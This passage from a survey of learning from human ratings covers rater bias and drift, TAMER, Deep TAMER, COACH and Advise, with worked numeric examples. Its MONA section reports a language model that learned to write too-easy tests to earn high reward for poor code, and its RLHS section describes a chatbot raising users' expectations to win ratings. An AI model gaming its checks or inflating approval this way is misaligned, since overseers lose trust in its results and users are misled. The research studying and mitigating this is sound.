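| Random error: one rater watches four times | 4, 8, 5, 7 | 6 | The average settles near 6 |
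| Personal baseline: the rater is strict | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | The average stays at 4 |
| Drift: the rater grows more generous | 6, 7, 8, 9 | 7.5 | The average moves with the rater |
| Real disagreement: two raters value speed and two value care | 9, 9, 3, 3 | 6 | The average stays at 6, a score nobody gave |

The random error in an average rating shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings. If a single score is typically off by 2 points, the average of four is off by about 1 and the average of a hundred by about 0.2. But if a strict rater consistently scores 2 points too low, their average is still 2 points too low after a hundred ratings. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes a similar point about comparisons. If a rater's state shifts their judgements independently on each occasion, around a stable preference, the shifts act like ordinary noise, but a persistent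 shift may not cancel out.

A strict rater can hide an agent's progress. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) models a score as the sum of the agent's quality, the rater's severity and random error. The study covers 2,611 recordings of job interviews conducted by an AI agent, which human reviewers scored between March and August 2026. One reviewer worked alone until May, when a second joined and took about half of each batch. On the same batches, the two reviewers' scores differed by 0.79 standard deviations. If the stricter reviewer scored half of a batch instead of none of it, the batch's average would fall by about 0.4 standard deviations with no change in the agent.

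A firm was using human ratings to monitor an agent, and the raw scores levelled off when a harsher reviewer arrived. After correcting for reviewer severity, the researchers found that the agent had improved by 0.53 standard deviations over the whole period. If the firm had been training the agent on the raw scores, the agent would have received lower ratings for the same behaviour.

The correction works because the two reviewers scored recordings from the same batches, but it assumes each reviewer's severity stayed constant. The drift that Yu and colleagues found makes this assumption risky. If a single rater scores only new clips, higher ratings could mean that the agent has improved or that the rater has become more generous. Having the rater score some old clips again, as Yu and colleagues did, distinguishes between these explanations.

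Raters can also stretch or compress the scale. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, used scores from 0 to 100 that 1,394 people had given to language models' responses. Raj fitted a baseline and a stretch for each person, and pulled both towards the group's average when that person had given few ratings. Compared with using the same baseline and stretch for everyone, this reduced the typical error in predicting people's scores by 8.58%, from 25.5 points to about 23. People therefore do use the scale differently, but correcting for this left most of the error. The rest could come from random error, differences in taste or weaknesses in the reward model.

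Real disagreement needs a different remedy. An agent trained on the average would treat the clip in the last row of the table as middling, although every rater thought it either very good or poor. Someone has to either decide whether speed or care matters more or train separate agents for people who want different things.

### How the robot and the teacher change the feedback

Since ratings can depend on how an agent has been behaving, a change in the agent's behaviour can also look like inconsistency in the rater. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a related effect when people physically corrected a robot. Sixty participants supervised a robot arm that placed coloured shapes into matching holes, and could push the arm whenever they thought it needed help. The arm followed a script in which it was on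 course to succeed in 75% of 64 trials for half of the participants, and in 25% for the other half.

People missed 2.8% of the corrections the better robot needed and 11.3% of those the worse robot needed. They also interrupted 9.8% of the better robot's successful moves, compared with 2.0% of the worse robot's. Wang and colleagues had expected people to trust the better robot and let more of its mistakes pass. They suggest that people instead hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt.

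Tiredness might explain some of the misses, since the worse robot needed three times as many corrections. But participants missed more corrections in the first half of the session than in the second, which suggests they were learning what to expect. If a system treats a missing correction as approval, each miss can teach it that a failed move was correct.

In a virtual-reality experiment reported in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026), people gave feedback on how a robot moved around them, either when the system asked or when they chose to. Volunteered feedback was a better guide than requested feedback to how safe people later said they had felt.

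Even a consistent teacher can give scores that are hard to learn from. In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, Georgiou, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 36 people to score a robot from 1 to 10 as it played the card game Set. Each card has a number, a shape, a colour and a fill. The player looks for three cards that, on each feature, are either all the same or all different. Every board of twelve cards had exactly one solution.

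Participants nearly always gave the solution top marks but differed in how they gave partial credit. Nine based it on how many of the chosen cards belonged to the solution, seven on how many features satisfied the rule, and 20 on both. On average, a simple formula using these two counts explained 84% of the variation in a participant's scores, so most people applied a fairly steady standard.

Georgiou and colleagues then used each person's formula to score choices on 10 million smaller boards and trained a separate neural network on each set of scores. On 1,000 new boards, the networks' success rates ranged from 3.2% to 100%. Teachers who knew more about machine learning or had played Set before did not produce significantly better networks.

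Random error and drift cannot explain this gap, because the formulas always gave the same score to the same choice. The gap may exist because some kinds of partial credit are much harder to predict. A network can count the satisfied features from the three chosen cards alone, but it has to find the solution before it can count how many of those cards belong to it.

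## Reading a rating as the value of an action

A rater who calls a move "good" may already have considered what it will lead to. Someone watching a game of checkers might object to a move that loses no pieces because they can see it will lose some later. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009) use this example in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* to explain the idea behind TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). The agent only needs to learn which actions the rater likes in each state and take the one the rater likes best.

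Knox and Stone (2008) described the first version of TAMER, which needed enough time between actions for a person to rate each one. A year later they extended it to faster tasks.

### From ratings to a policy

A TAMER agent learns a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the rating the trainer would give for action a in state s. In the basic version, the agent repeats four steps:

1. Check whether the trainer has given a rating h since the last action.
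2. If so, calculate the error, h − Ĥ(s, a), for the rated action, and adjust the model to make the error smaller.
3. Observe the new state and predict the rating for every available action.
4. Take the action with the highest predicted rating.

Suppose the dog at the fork starts with a predicted rating of 0 for both paths, and each adjustment removes a fifth of the error. The dog happens to turn right and the rater gives −1, so the prediction for turning right falls to −0.2. Next time the dog turns left, because 0 is now the higher prediction. A rating of +1 then raises the prediction for turning left to 0.2. Both predictions are still far from the rater's −1 and +1, but they are in the right order, and only the order affects which way the dog turns.

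The dog tried the left path without any random exploration, because the rater's punishment for turning right made turning left look better. Knox and Stone found that this was enough exploration for their tasks. This depends on the rater knowing that a better action exists. If the rater had given +0.5 for turning right, because the dog was at least moving, the dog would have kept turning right.

The agent also needs a rule for steps the trainer doesn't rate. The 2009 version learned nothing from these steps, since the trainer might have stopped paying attention or might have left because the agent was already doing well. In their later maze experiments, Knox and Stone counted each unrated step as a rating of 0.

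Choosing the action with the highest predicted rating is the same as using a discount factor of 0. At γ = 0, the return r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … reduces to r₁, so an action's value is the immediate reward the agent expects for it. If the predicted rating Ĥ is that reward, Ĥ is both the reward model and the action-value function. On this reading, according to Zhang and colleagues, the rating is roughly the action's value under the policy the trainer has in mind. The agent's discount factor can be 0 because the trainer considers later consequences when rating the action.

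Adding up ratings of this kind would count the future twice. Suppose a rater at the fork gives every step its exact action value, with a reward of 10 at the door and a discount factor γ of 0.9. The two steps of the left path get ratings of 9 and 10, and the four steps of the right path get 7.29, 8.1, 9 and 10. An agent that compares the ratings at the fork goes left, because 9 is more than 7.29. But an agent that adds up the ratings, discounting later ones by γ, gets 18 for the left path and 29.16 for the right, so it takes the longer path even though every rating is correct.

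With γ at 0, the agent's problem becomes supervised learning, or learning from examples paired with the right answers. Each rated action is an example, and its rating is the answer. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent often estimates an action's value from its own estimates of the value of later actions, which are poor early in training. A TAMER agent avoids this problem. The ratings for an action can still change, because trainers may raise their standards as the agent improves, so Knox and Stone recommended models that update a little at a time and give more weight to recent ratings.

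### Sharing a late rating among recent steps

In Tetris, Knox and Stone counted each placement of a piece as one action. The agent placed less than one piece per second, so trainers could rate each placement separately. In Mountain Car, their other test task, the agent chose an action about every 150 milliseconds. This was too fast for trainers to rate each action separately, so a rating could refer to any of several recent steps.

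To deal with this, Knox and Stone treated the delay between an action and its rating as random, with a probability density f. They assumed that each rating refers to a single step, and gave each step credit equal to the probability that it was the one the trainer meant:

cᵢ = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = tᵢ₋₁ to x = tᵢ

Step i began tᵢ seconds before the rating and ended tᵢ₋₁ seconds before it. The credits for all the steps add up to 1.

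For Mountain Car, they assumed that every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely and that no other delay was possible. The density is therefore 1/0.4 = 2.5 within that range and 0 outside it. If a rating arrives just as a step ends, the four latest steps receive these credits:

| Step | Seconds before the rating | Time within the 0.2–0.6 range | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | 0 to 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
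| Second latest | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.10 s | 0.25 |
| Third latest | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.15 s | 0.375 |
| Fourth latest | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.15 s | 0.375 |

The agent compares the rating with the average of its predictions for these steps, weighted by credit. Suppose it predicted 0.4 for the second most recent step, 0.8 for the third and 0 for the fourth. The weighted average is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.375 × 0.8 + 0.375 × 0 = 0.4. If the trainer gives +1, the error is 0.6, and the agent raises its predictions for these steps, generally by more for steps with more credit.

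The minimum delay of 0.2 seconds is consistent with William Hockley's 1984 study of response times in visual searches. Knox and colleagues proposed a density that rises quickly and then tails off, as Hockley's response times did. They expected delays to vary between people and tasks, and suggested adjusting the density to each trainer's measured reaction time.

This method can only apply ratings to past actions, so when people give a rating to guide the next action, it applies the rating to the wrong one. Knox and colleagues give the example of an owner who shouts "No!" at a dog staring at a cupcake, to stop the dog from eating it.

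### Fast learning and a lower ceiling

For Tetris, Knox and Stone described the board with 22 numbers, such as the height of each column and the number of holes. The agent predicted each rating from how placing a piece would change these numbers. Nine people trained agents. Four had no background in computer science, and none knew how the agent learned. After two practice runs, their agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game by the third game.

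Knox and Stone compared this with published results for agents that learned without a trainer:

| Method | Lines at game 3 | Peak lines per game | Games needed to reach peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | About 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | About 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy method | About 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

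The last two methods are forms of policy search, which tests whole policies and builds on the most successful ones. They learned nothing for hundreds of games but eventually cleared thousands of times as many lines as TAMER.

The table somewhat overstates TAMER's lead in speed. One variant of the relational method had reached about 42 lines by its third game, but its designers rejected it because it had lost that ability by the fifth. TAMER's scores did not collapse, but most trainers had stopped giving ratings by the end of the fifth game, so most of the agents were no longer changing. TAMER did unlearn some behaviour on a robot that MacGlashan and colleagues trained years later.

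The trainers stopped because they thought they could not make the agents play any better. Knox and Stone suspected that the learning method caused the low peak in performance. Some of the far more successful agents also used a weighted sum of board features, so a policy based on one can play very well. But a weighted sum of the same features might be too simple to predict people's ratings, or the fixed size of TAMER's adjustments might have limited the agents' play. The trainers may also have been unable to distinguish a good placement from a slightly better one. The experiment does not show which of these mattered most.

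In Mountain Car, the agent must drive a simulated car out of a valley. The engine is too weak for the car to climb straight up, so it must first roll back and forth to build up speed. Nineteen people trained agents for three runs of 20 attempts each, and Knox and Stone left out the first run as practice. They compared the results with two agents that used Sarsa, a standard algorithm for learning action values from environment reward. They had tuned one for its total reward over the first three attempts and the other for its total over 20.

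On average, the TAMER agents consistently did better than the Sarsa agent tuned for three attempts. They also did better than the one tuned for 20 during the first five attempts, and about as well after that. Agents taught by the five best trainers consistently did better than both Sarsa agents, while those taught by the five worst did somewhat worse than the Sarsa agent tuned for 20. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other 15.

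This comparison doesn't count the trainers' practice run or the at least 50 rounds of adjustments Knox and Stone made to tune the Sarsa agents. Even so, ratings can produce a reasonable policy after very few attempts, as they did in both tasks. The evidence that agents trained on ratings end up performing worse than Sarsa agents comes mainly from Tetris, since in Mountain Car the Sarsa agents only caught up. Knox and Stone proposed relying on ratings early in training and on environment reward, where it exists, for fine-tuning.

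### Learning from the screen

The Tetris agent depended on people choosing useful descriptions of the board. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) wanted an agent to learn the Atari game Bowling from its pixels instead. The agent's input was the two latest game images, a total of 51,200 numbers, and a person could not give enough ratings in a short session to teach a large neural network what those pixels meant.

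Warnell and colleagues therefore trained most of the network before anyone gave a rating. They used images from random play to train one part to compress the images into 100 numbers and another to reconstruct the images from those numbers. This taught the first part to keep the information needed to describe the screen. They then kept that part fixed and used the trainer's ratings only to train a much smaller network, which predicted the rating of each of the game's four actions.

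The second addition was a store of past ratings, each kept with the steps it might refer to. Trainers gave a rating about once every 25 steps, but the agent also learned from a sample of stored ratings every 10 steps. It could therefore use each of the roughly 1,000 ratings from a 15-minute session many times, whereas the original TAMER used each rating only once.

Warnell and colleagues also changed how the agent learned from a rating that might refer to several steps. Suppose two steps each have a credit of 0.5 and the rating is +1. If the agent predicts 2 for one step and 0 for the other, the original TAMER rule finds no error, because the predictions average 1. Deep TAMER compares each prediction with the rating separately, so it pushes both towards 1.

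Nine people each trained a Deep TAMER agent for 15 minutes, after a 10-minute practice session. On average, the agents passed their trainers' average score after seven minutes and a professional game tester's score after 15. Six of the nine agents ended up playing better than their trainers. Nine other people trained agents with the original TAMER, which learned no useful policy from the same images. Two deep reinforcement learning methods that relied on the game score also failed within 15 minutes, and earlier work had found that such methods still did poorly after at least 50 million steps.

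These results showed that an agent could learn from raw images with a short session of ratings, at least in one game where throws are easy to judge. Deep TAMER differed from the original TAMER in its network, its reuse of ratings and its error rule, so the results don't show how much each change contributed.

The version of COACH that learned from pixels in Minecraft used a similar approach. Learned models of human judgements also spread well beyond games, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes TAMER as one of the first methods to resemble the modern training of language models with human feedback. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) builds on GUIDE, a system that trains a model on live ratings so that learning can continue after the person leaves. Because raters' standards change over time, *Pref-GUIDE* converts ratings given within a short period into comparisons instead of using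 the raw scores.

### How far ahead raters look

Knox and colleagues conjectured that ratings already include long-term effects, but had not tested this directly. If they were exactly right, an agent would gain nothing by looking further ahead than the next rating. Knox and Stone tested different discount factors on the 19 Mountain Car reward models, including on a continuing version of the task. In that version, the car did best on average at γ = 0.7, where it needed 8.4 fewer steps per attempt than at γ = 0. This difference could have been due to chance, and performance fell steadily above 0.7, though the trainers had rated agents that used γ = 0.

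Agents with γ at 0 can succeed as long as the best action in each state gets the highest rating, so their success does not prove that people rate actions by their long-term value. A rater who marks every move as correct or incorrect can meet this condition without estimating any future reward, and Ho and colleagues found that many people rate in roughly this way. TAMER can therefore work even when its interpretation of the ratings is wrong.

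The condition is easiest to meet when the rater can see everything that matters and knows what each action will lead to. In Mountain Car, a rater who judged only by the distance to the top would punish the car for reversing, even when it needed to reverse to build up speed. The trainers could avoid this mistake because the task was simple enough to understand.

Warnell and colleagues found that trainers in Bowling tended to rate a throw only after the pins had fallen, typically 2 to 4 seconds after the actions that mattered. Deep TAMER allowed for this by treating delays from 0.2 to 4 seconds as equally likely, which gave about 53% of the credit to actions more than 2 seconds old. Agents learned less well when Warnell and colleagues instead used the delay distribution that Knox and colleagues had based on reaction times, which gives such actions only about 1% of the credit.

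A wider delay range helps only if the wait is fairly short. At Bowling's 20 steps per second, a range of 0.2 to 4 seconds covers 76 steps. A five-minute range would cover about 6,000, and most of the credit would go to steps that had nothing to do with the rating.

Raters who don't wait to see an action's outcome have to predict it, and they can get it wrong. *RLHS* (2025) gives the example of chatbots that advise customers. If users rate the advice on the spot, their ratings depend on how well they expect it to turn out, so a chatbot can earn higher ratings by raising their expectations. *RLHS* proposes showing evaluators a simulated outcome before they rate the advice.

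Even experts can fail to recognise a good action. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of move 37 of a 2016 Go game between the program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and only later recognised it as brilliant. If a TAMER agent had made this move, an expert rating it immediately would probably have taught the agent to avoid it.

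Farquhar and colleagues see a safety benefit in this limit. Their method, MONA, also sets the discount factor to 0 and has an overseer reward each action by how useful the overseer expects it to be in the future. The agent therefore has no incentive to learn plans whose benefits the overseer cannot foresee, including harmful plans that would earn high rewards later.

"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" describes an experiment in which a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were too easy, so it earned high rewards for poor code. With MONA, the model's measured reward was lower, but its code did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

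MONA also keeps the agent from learning good plans that the overseer cannot understand. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, because they considered the risks from those systems limited. MONA requires the overseer to judge actions without seeing their results. When approval depended on outcomes, the agent could again learn to exploit its reward over several steps, even with a discount factor of 0. Waiting for the pins to fall before rating, as the Bowling trainers did, would therefore undermine MONA's protection in a task where the agent could influence how its results looked.

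## Reading a rating as a comment on current behaviour or as evidence about the right action

When a trainer's praise fades because the agent has learned, TAMER lowers the rating it predicts for an action that is still right. COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), from MacGlashan and colleagues, avoids this mistake by assuming that the trainer has already compared the action with the agent's usual behaviour. Advise, an older method, avoids it by ignoring the size of the rating and counting it only as evidence for or against the action.

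### How praise changes as a learner improves

In behaviour analysis, the study of how rewards and punishments change behaviour, trainers learn to adjust their feedback to what the learner already does. MacGlashan and colleagues discuss three such strategies. With diminishing returns, the trainer praises a good action less as the learner adopts it. With differential feedback, the trainer gives bigger rewards for bigger improvements. With stepwise praise, the trainer rewards a mediocre action while it is still an improvement and punishes it once the learner can do better.

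The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), follows all these patterns. Suppose the fork from earlier has a third path that reaches the house in six steps. With a reward of 10 at the door and γ at 0.9, the action values are 9 for the short path, 7.29 for the middle one and 5.90 for the long one. If the dog nearly always takes one path, V is close to that path's value.

| The dog nearly always takes | Advantage of long path | Advantage of middle path | Advantage of short path |
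|---|---|---|---|
| Long path | 0 | +1.39 | +3.10 |
| Middle path | −1.39 | 0 | +1.71 |
| Short path | −3.10 | −1.71 | 0 |

In the last column, the reward for taking the short path falls to zero as the dog improves. In the middle column, the dog earns praise for taking the middle path at first and a scolding for it later. In the top row, the reward is larger for the larger improvement.

These strategies also make a trainer's work easier. If praise fades to zero and a rating of zero leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged, the trainer can stop giving ratings without having to switch the agent from training to normal use. Stepwise praise guides the agent towards the best action even if it has never tried it.

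Real raters match the advantage only roughly, as the low ratings for the virtual dog that always took a detour showed.

### How COACH changes the policy

Many reinforcement learning programs have two parts. An actor chooses the actions, and a critic estimates how much better or worse each step went than expected. The critic's output is an estimate of the advantage, so MacGlashan and colleagues removed the critic and used the person's rating in its place. After each rating f, COACH changes the policy by

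Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here θ is the set of adjustable numbers that determine the policy, and α sets the size of each change. The gradient ∇π(s, a) is the direction to move θ to make action a more likely. Dividing by π(s, a), the action's current probability, stops common actions from being favoured just because they receive more ratings.

Suppose the dog chooses left or right with equal probability, based on a preference score for each, and α is 0.2. If it goes left and gets a rating of +1, the score for left rises by 0.1 and the score for right falls by 0.1, so the probability of going left rises to 0.55. A rating of +0.2 would raise it to 0.51, and a rating of −1 would lower it to 0.45. Any positive rating makes the action more likely, even if it is lower than earlier ratings.

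COACH's mathematical guarantee requires ratings that, on average, equal the action value minus an amount that is the same for every action in a given state. With such ratings, the updates lead to a local optimum, which is a policy that no small change would improve. Advantages meet this condition, and so do the ratings of a trainer who adds 0.2 to every advantage, because the extra praise cancels out over many choices. In a short session it may not cancel out, because it reinforces whichever action the dog happens to try first.

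The trainer would have to see the agent's policy to give exact advantages, but people have to estimate the policy by watching what the agent does.

To credit a rating to the action taken a fixed number of steps earlier, d, and partly to older ones, COACH keeps an eligibility trace, a decaying record of past actions:

e ← λe + ∇π / π, for the action taken d steps ago

θ ← θ + α × f × e

The decay rate λ is a number from 0 to 1. At 0, the rating affects only the action from d steps ago, and at values near 1 it also affects much older actions.

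### Five behaviours on a robot

MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to train a TurtleBot, a wheeled robot. Every 33 milliseconds it chose among five actions: forward, backward, turn clockwise, turn anticlockwise and stay still. Its software reduced the camera image to coarse measurements of a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top. The trainer, a co-author of the paper, could not see these measurements and gave ratings of −1, +1 or +4 with a games controller.

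The researchers set the delay to 6 steps, or about 0.2 seconds. For ratings of −1 and +1 they set λ to 0.95, so a rating affected an action taken 0.8 seconds earlier about 40% as much as one taken 0.2 seconds earlier. For +4 they set λ to 0.9999, which means the effect takes nearly four minutes to halve. That is longer than any of the training sessions, so a +4 reinforced almost everything the robot had done in the session.

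The robot learned all five behaviours, each in under two minutes, including the time the trainer spent checking it. TAMER, given the same camera measurements, learned only the first three.

| Behaviour | What the robot learned to do | COACH | TAMER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push–pull | Approach the ball when far away, back off when near | Learned | Learned |
| Hide | Back off from the ball when near, turn away when far | Learned | Learned |
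| Ball following | Go to the ball | Learned | Learned |
| Alternate | Go back and forth between ball and cylinder | Learned | Failed |
| Cylinder navigation | Go to the cylinder | Learned | Failed |

For the alternating behaviour, the trainer first taught the robot to approach the ball and turn away once it was near, then taught it the same routine with the cylinder. With both objects present, the COACH robot moved between them. The TAMER robot had forgotten some of what it had learned about the ball by the time it finished training with the cylinder, and it drifted off course.

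To teach cylinder navigation, the trainer used a technique from animal training and taught the robot to follow the ball as a lure. The trainer then used the ball to lead the robot to the cylinder and gave a single +4 for the whole approach. TAMER credited ratings only to actions from the previous 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, so one rating could not reinforce the whole approach.

The researchers also built a case to explain the forgetting. They wanted the robot to stay still whenever it saw the ball and to move forward if it saw only the cylinder. They taught TAMER to stay by giving many rewards in quick succession, which added up to a large signal, and then taught it to move forward for the cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still. They gave it one ordinary reward for staying still, and it moved forward.

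Suppose TAMER predicted 3 for staying and 2.5 for moving forward. If the agent then receives a reward of 1 for staying and removes half of the error, its prediction for staying drops to 2 and moving forward becomes the better option. With the same reward, COACH would have made staying more likely.

The study shows that COACH can work on a physical robot with a skilled trainer, but it is weaker evidence that COACH suits people better than TAMER does. The only trainer had helped write the paper and deliberately used the fading and differential feedback that COACH was built for. The researchers also reported which behaviours each method learned but did not measure performance over repeated trials.

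### When the ratings are not advantages

MacGlashan and colleagues also tested three algorithms, one of which was Q-learning, a standard algorithm for maximising total reward. They gave each algorithm three kinds of simulated feedback on a grid of 8 by 5 cells, where the agent had to reach the far corner without crossing a row of forbidden cells. Task feedback gave +5 at the goal, −1 on forbidden cells and 0 elsewhere. Action feedback added +1 for every correct step. Improvement feedback was the exact advantage under the agent's current policy.

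| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Learned well | Could fail | Poor without a trace, reasonable with λ = 0.9 |
| Action | Failed, by looping to collect praise | Best | Nearly as good |
| Improvement | Slow; 14% of runs still failed after 100 attempts | Comparable to COACH after about 10 attempts at the median, but 29% of runs never improved | Best |

Each algorithm did well on the feedback it was designed for, and COACH did best on the other kinds. TAMER's 29% failure rate might not apply to its usual version, because the rule printed in the paper for this test adds a fraction of each rating to a running total instead of correcting a prediction.

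Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, examined whether COACH's guarantee holds for other kinds of feedback. They considered one-step rewards, advantages, and "policy feedback", which is 1 for a correct action and 0 otherwise. They state in the abstract that COACH can behave sub-optimally under all three, but in their analysis they find that it should converge under advantage feedback and can settle on a poor policy under the other two.

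COACH can choose the wrong action because it has no discount factor. In one example, an agent can go right for an immediate 10, or left for 4 now and 10 a step later. With a discount factor of γ, going left is worth 4 + 10γ, which is less than 10 when γ is below 0.6. At γ = 0.5, going left is worth 9, so the agent should go right. But COACH counts the left route as 14 and goes left whatever γ is.

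Shah and colleagues proposed episodic COACH, or E-COACH, which counts the steps since the run began and multiplies the update at step t by γᵗ. It also stops the trace from decaying. They proved that it converges under all three kinds of feedback by showing that its updates match, on average, those of REINFORCE, an established algorithm. With advantages, for instance, later ratings average out to zero, so including them adds noise but doesn't change the average direction of the updates. "Converges" here means reaching a local optimum or a saddle point, where learning can stall, and not necessarily the best policy.

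The proof for policy feedback also relies on adding up correct actions over a run that never ends. If the run ends at the house, looping beside the door earns a higher discounted total than going in whenever γ is above 0.62, as in the earlier example where stepping back earned 0. E-COACH adds up discounted ratings, so it can learn this loop. COACH with a short trace largely avoids it because it hardly adds up ratings.

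Shah and colleagues note that people rarely give one-step rewards as feedback, so COACH's weakness with them may matter little in practice. Their tests of E-COACH used simulated feedback on a 10-by-10 grid.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) introduced Deep COACH, a version of COACH for Minecraft. It needed several additions to the basic algorithm so that a person could still supply enough ratings.

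### Counting ratings as votes

In *Policy Shaping* (2013), Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues instead assumed that the rater knows the right action but that some ratings reach the agent with the wrong sign, whatever the cause. As *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) points out, if ratings were never wrong, the agent could just keep the actions marked right and drop the ones marked wrong. Griffith and colleagues' algorithm, Advise, allows for mistakes by treating each rating as a noisy vote. People often call the method policy shaping, after the paper's title.

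Let C be the chance that a rating is correct, and let d be the number of "right" votes for an action minus the number of "wrong" votes. If the action was as likely to be right as wrong before anyone voted, the probability that it is right is

C^d / (C^d + (1 − C)^d)

With C = 0.8, each "right" vote multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4. Three "right" votes give odds of 64 to 1, or a probability of about 0.985. An action without votes stays at 0.5. Only the difference between the number of "right" and "wrong" votes matters, so ten "right" votes and seven "wrong" ones also give 0.985. But that much disagreement would be surprising from a rater who is correct 80% of the time, and suggests that C is lower.

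Advise also learns from an environment reward, which gives the agent a second probability for each action. It multiplies these probabilities by the ones from the votes and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the agent's own experience gives 0.3 for going left and 0.7 for going right. Going left has three more "right" votes than "wrong" votes, while going right has a net count of zero. The products are 0.3 × 0.985 = 0.295 and 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, so after rescaling, the probability of going left rises from 0.3 to 0.46.

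This calculation allows both paths to be right. Griffith and colleagues mostly used a second version, in which each state has only one right action, so a vote for left is also a vote against right. The odds of 64 to 1 then apply directly to the choice between the paths, and the probability of going left rises to 0.96. In the first version, the same three votes leave the dog slightly more likely to go right.

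Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) argue in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* that the teacher's task is easier when the agent reads ratings as evidence about the right action than when it treats them as rewards. If the agent adds up its ratings, the teacher must punish a move that creates a problem by more than the total praise for later moves that limit the damage. A teacher who only marks moves as right or wrong doesn't need to balance punishment against praise.

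The votes must be about actions, though. *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Exploration Using Natural Language* (2017) states that critique in policy shaping judges the action taken, not the state it leads to. The people who approved of any move onto the garden path, even one away from the house, would mislead Advise.

A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the method, objected that subtracting "wrong" votes from "right" ones still turns the labels into values. The difference is a number, but Advise uses it to measure the amount of evidence and never adds it up along a route.

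### What simulated and human raters showed

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with simulated ratings on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. They compared it with three methods that convert ratings into numerical rewards. Each score below is the extra reward an agent collected over 300 games compared with an agent that learned without ratings, as a share of the maximum possible.

| Ratings | Game | Advise | Best of the other three |
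|---|---|---|---|
| Every action, always correct | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| 10% of actions, always correct | Pac-Man | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Half of actions, 80% correct | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Every action, 55% correct | Pac-Man | −0.01 | −0.33 |
| | Frogger | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Advise gained the most from good ratings, and nearly useless ones hardly harmed it. Part of its lead comes from the test design. Griffith and colleagues told Advise the true value of C, but they tuned the other methods for perfect ratings and kept those settings when the ratings were imperfect. They also added a small penalty to any extra right actions so that each state had only one. In a larger version of Frogger with 33,360 states, Advise still helped, while the other methods, with their old settings, made almost no difference.

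People taught the agents better than a simulated teacher did. Cederborg and colleagues asked 26 volunteers to rate recorded Pac-Man games on two boards, and set C to 0.7. The simulated teacher, which knew one reliable way to win, rated the same moves. Agents then played 1,000 games with each set of ratings.

| Teacher | Average score, first board | Average score, second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
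| Simulated | 444 | 372 |
| Human | 462 | 413 |

The simulated teacher marked every departure from its own strategy as wrong, even when the move was another good way to win, whereas people recognised several ways of winning. Cederborg and colleagues used the version of Advise that allows for this by scoring each action separately.

The ratings only made the agents learn faster, because all of them would eventually have learned these boards without help. The volunteers also rated games that the experimenters had played, not an improving agent, so the experiment could not show how Advise handles a rater whose standards rise.

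Advise keeps a separate count for each action in each state, so ratings from one state do not help it in similar states. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz trained a neural network to generalise from the ratings. In simulation, it matched or beat the comparison methods on average.

### Getting a rater's reliability wrong

With a real person, nobody knows C in advance. Griffith and colleagues tested wrong values of C on ratings that were 80% correct. When they set C to 0.55, three "right" ratings gave an action only a 0.65 probability of being right, and the agent learned about as slowly as if it had no ratings. When they set C to 1, the agent learned faster in both games. They warned that overestimating C can produce a worse policy when ratings are rare, because the agent has few other ratings to outweigh a mistaken one.

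The danger is much greater with a rater who is usually wrong. Suppose someone has misunderstood the task and gives correct ratings only 20% of the time. If the agent assumes 80%, it calculates a 98.5% probability that an action is right after three "right" ratings, when the true probability is 1.5%. If the agent instead uses the correct value of C, 0.2, it can treat "right" as evidence for "wrong", which makes this rater as useful as one who is correct 80% of the time, while ratings that are correct half the time provide no information.

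Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, estimated C for each rater during training. Their method alternates between two steps:

1. Use the current estimates of C and the agent's own experience to calculate the probability that each rated action is right.
2. Set the rater's new C to the share of their votes that agree with those probabilities.

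For example, suppose an action has four "right" votes and one "wrong" vote, and the agent gives it a 0.9 probability of being right. The new estimate of C from this action is (0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1)/5 = 0.74. The method averages these estimates over the actions the agent takes.

With eight simulated raters, whose true values of C ran from 0.2 to 0.9, the estimates converged on the right values. The agent learned faster than it did with C fixed at 0.8 for everyone or without ratings. Yamagata and colleagues relied on the environment reward to anchor the estimates. An agent could not use votes alone to distinguish a rater who is always right from one who is always wrong, because both are perfectly consistent.

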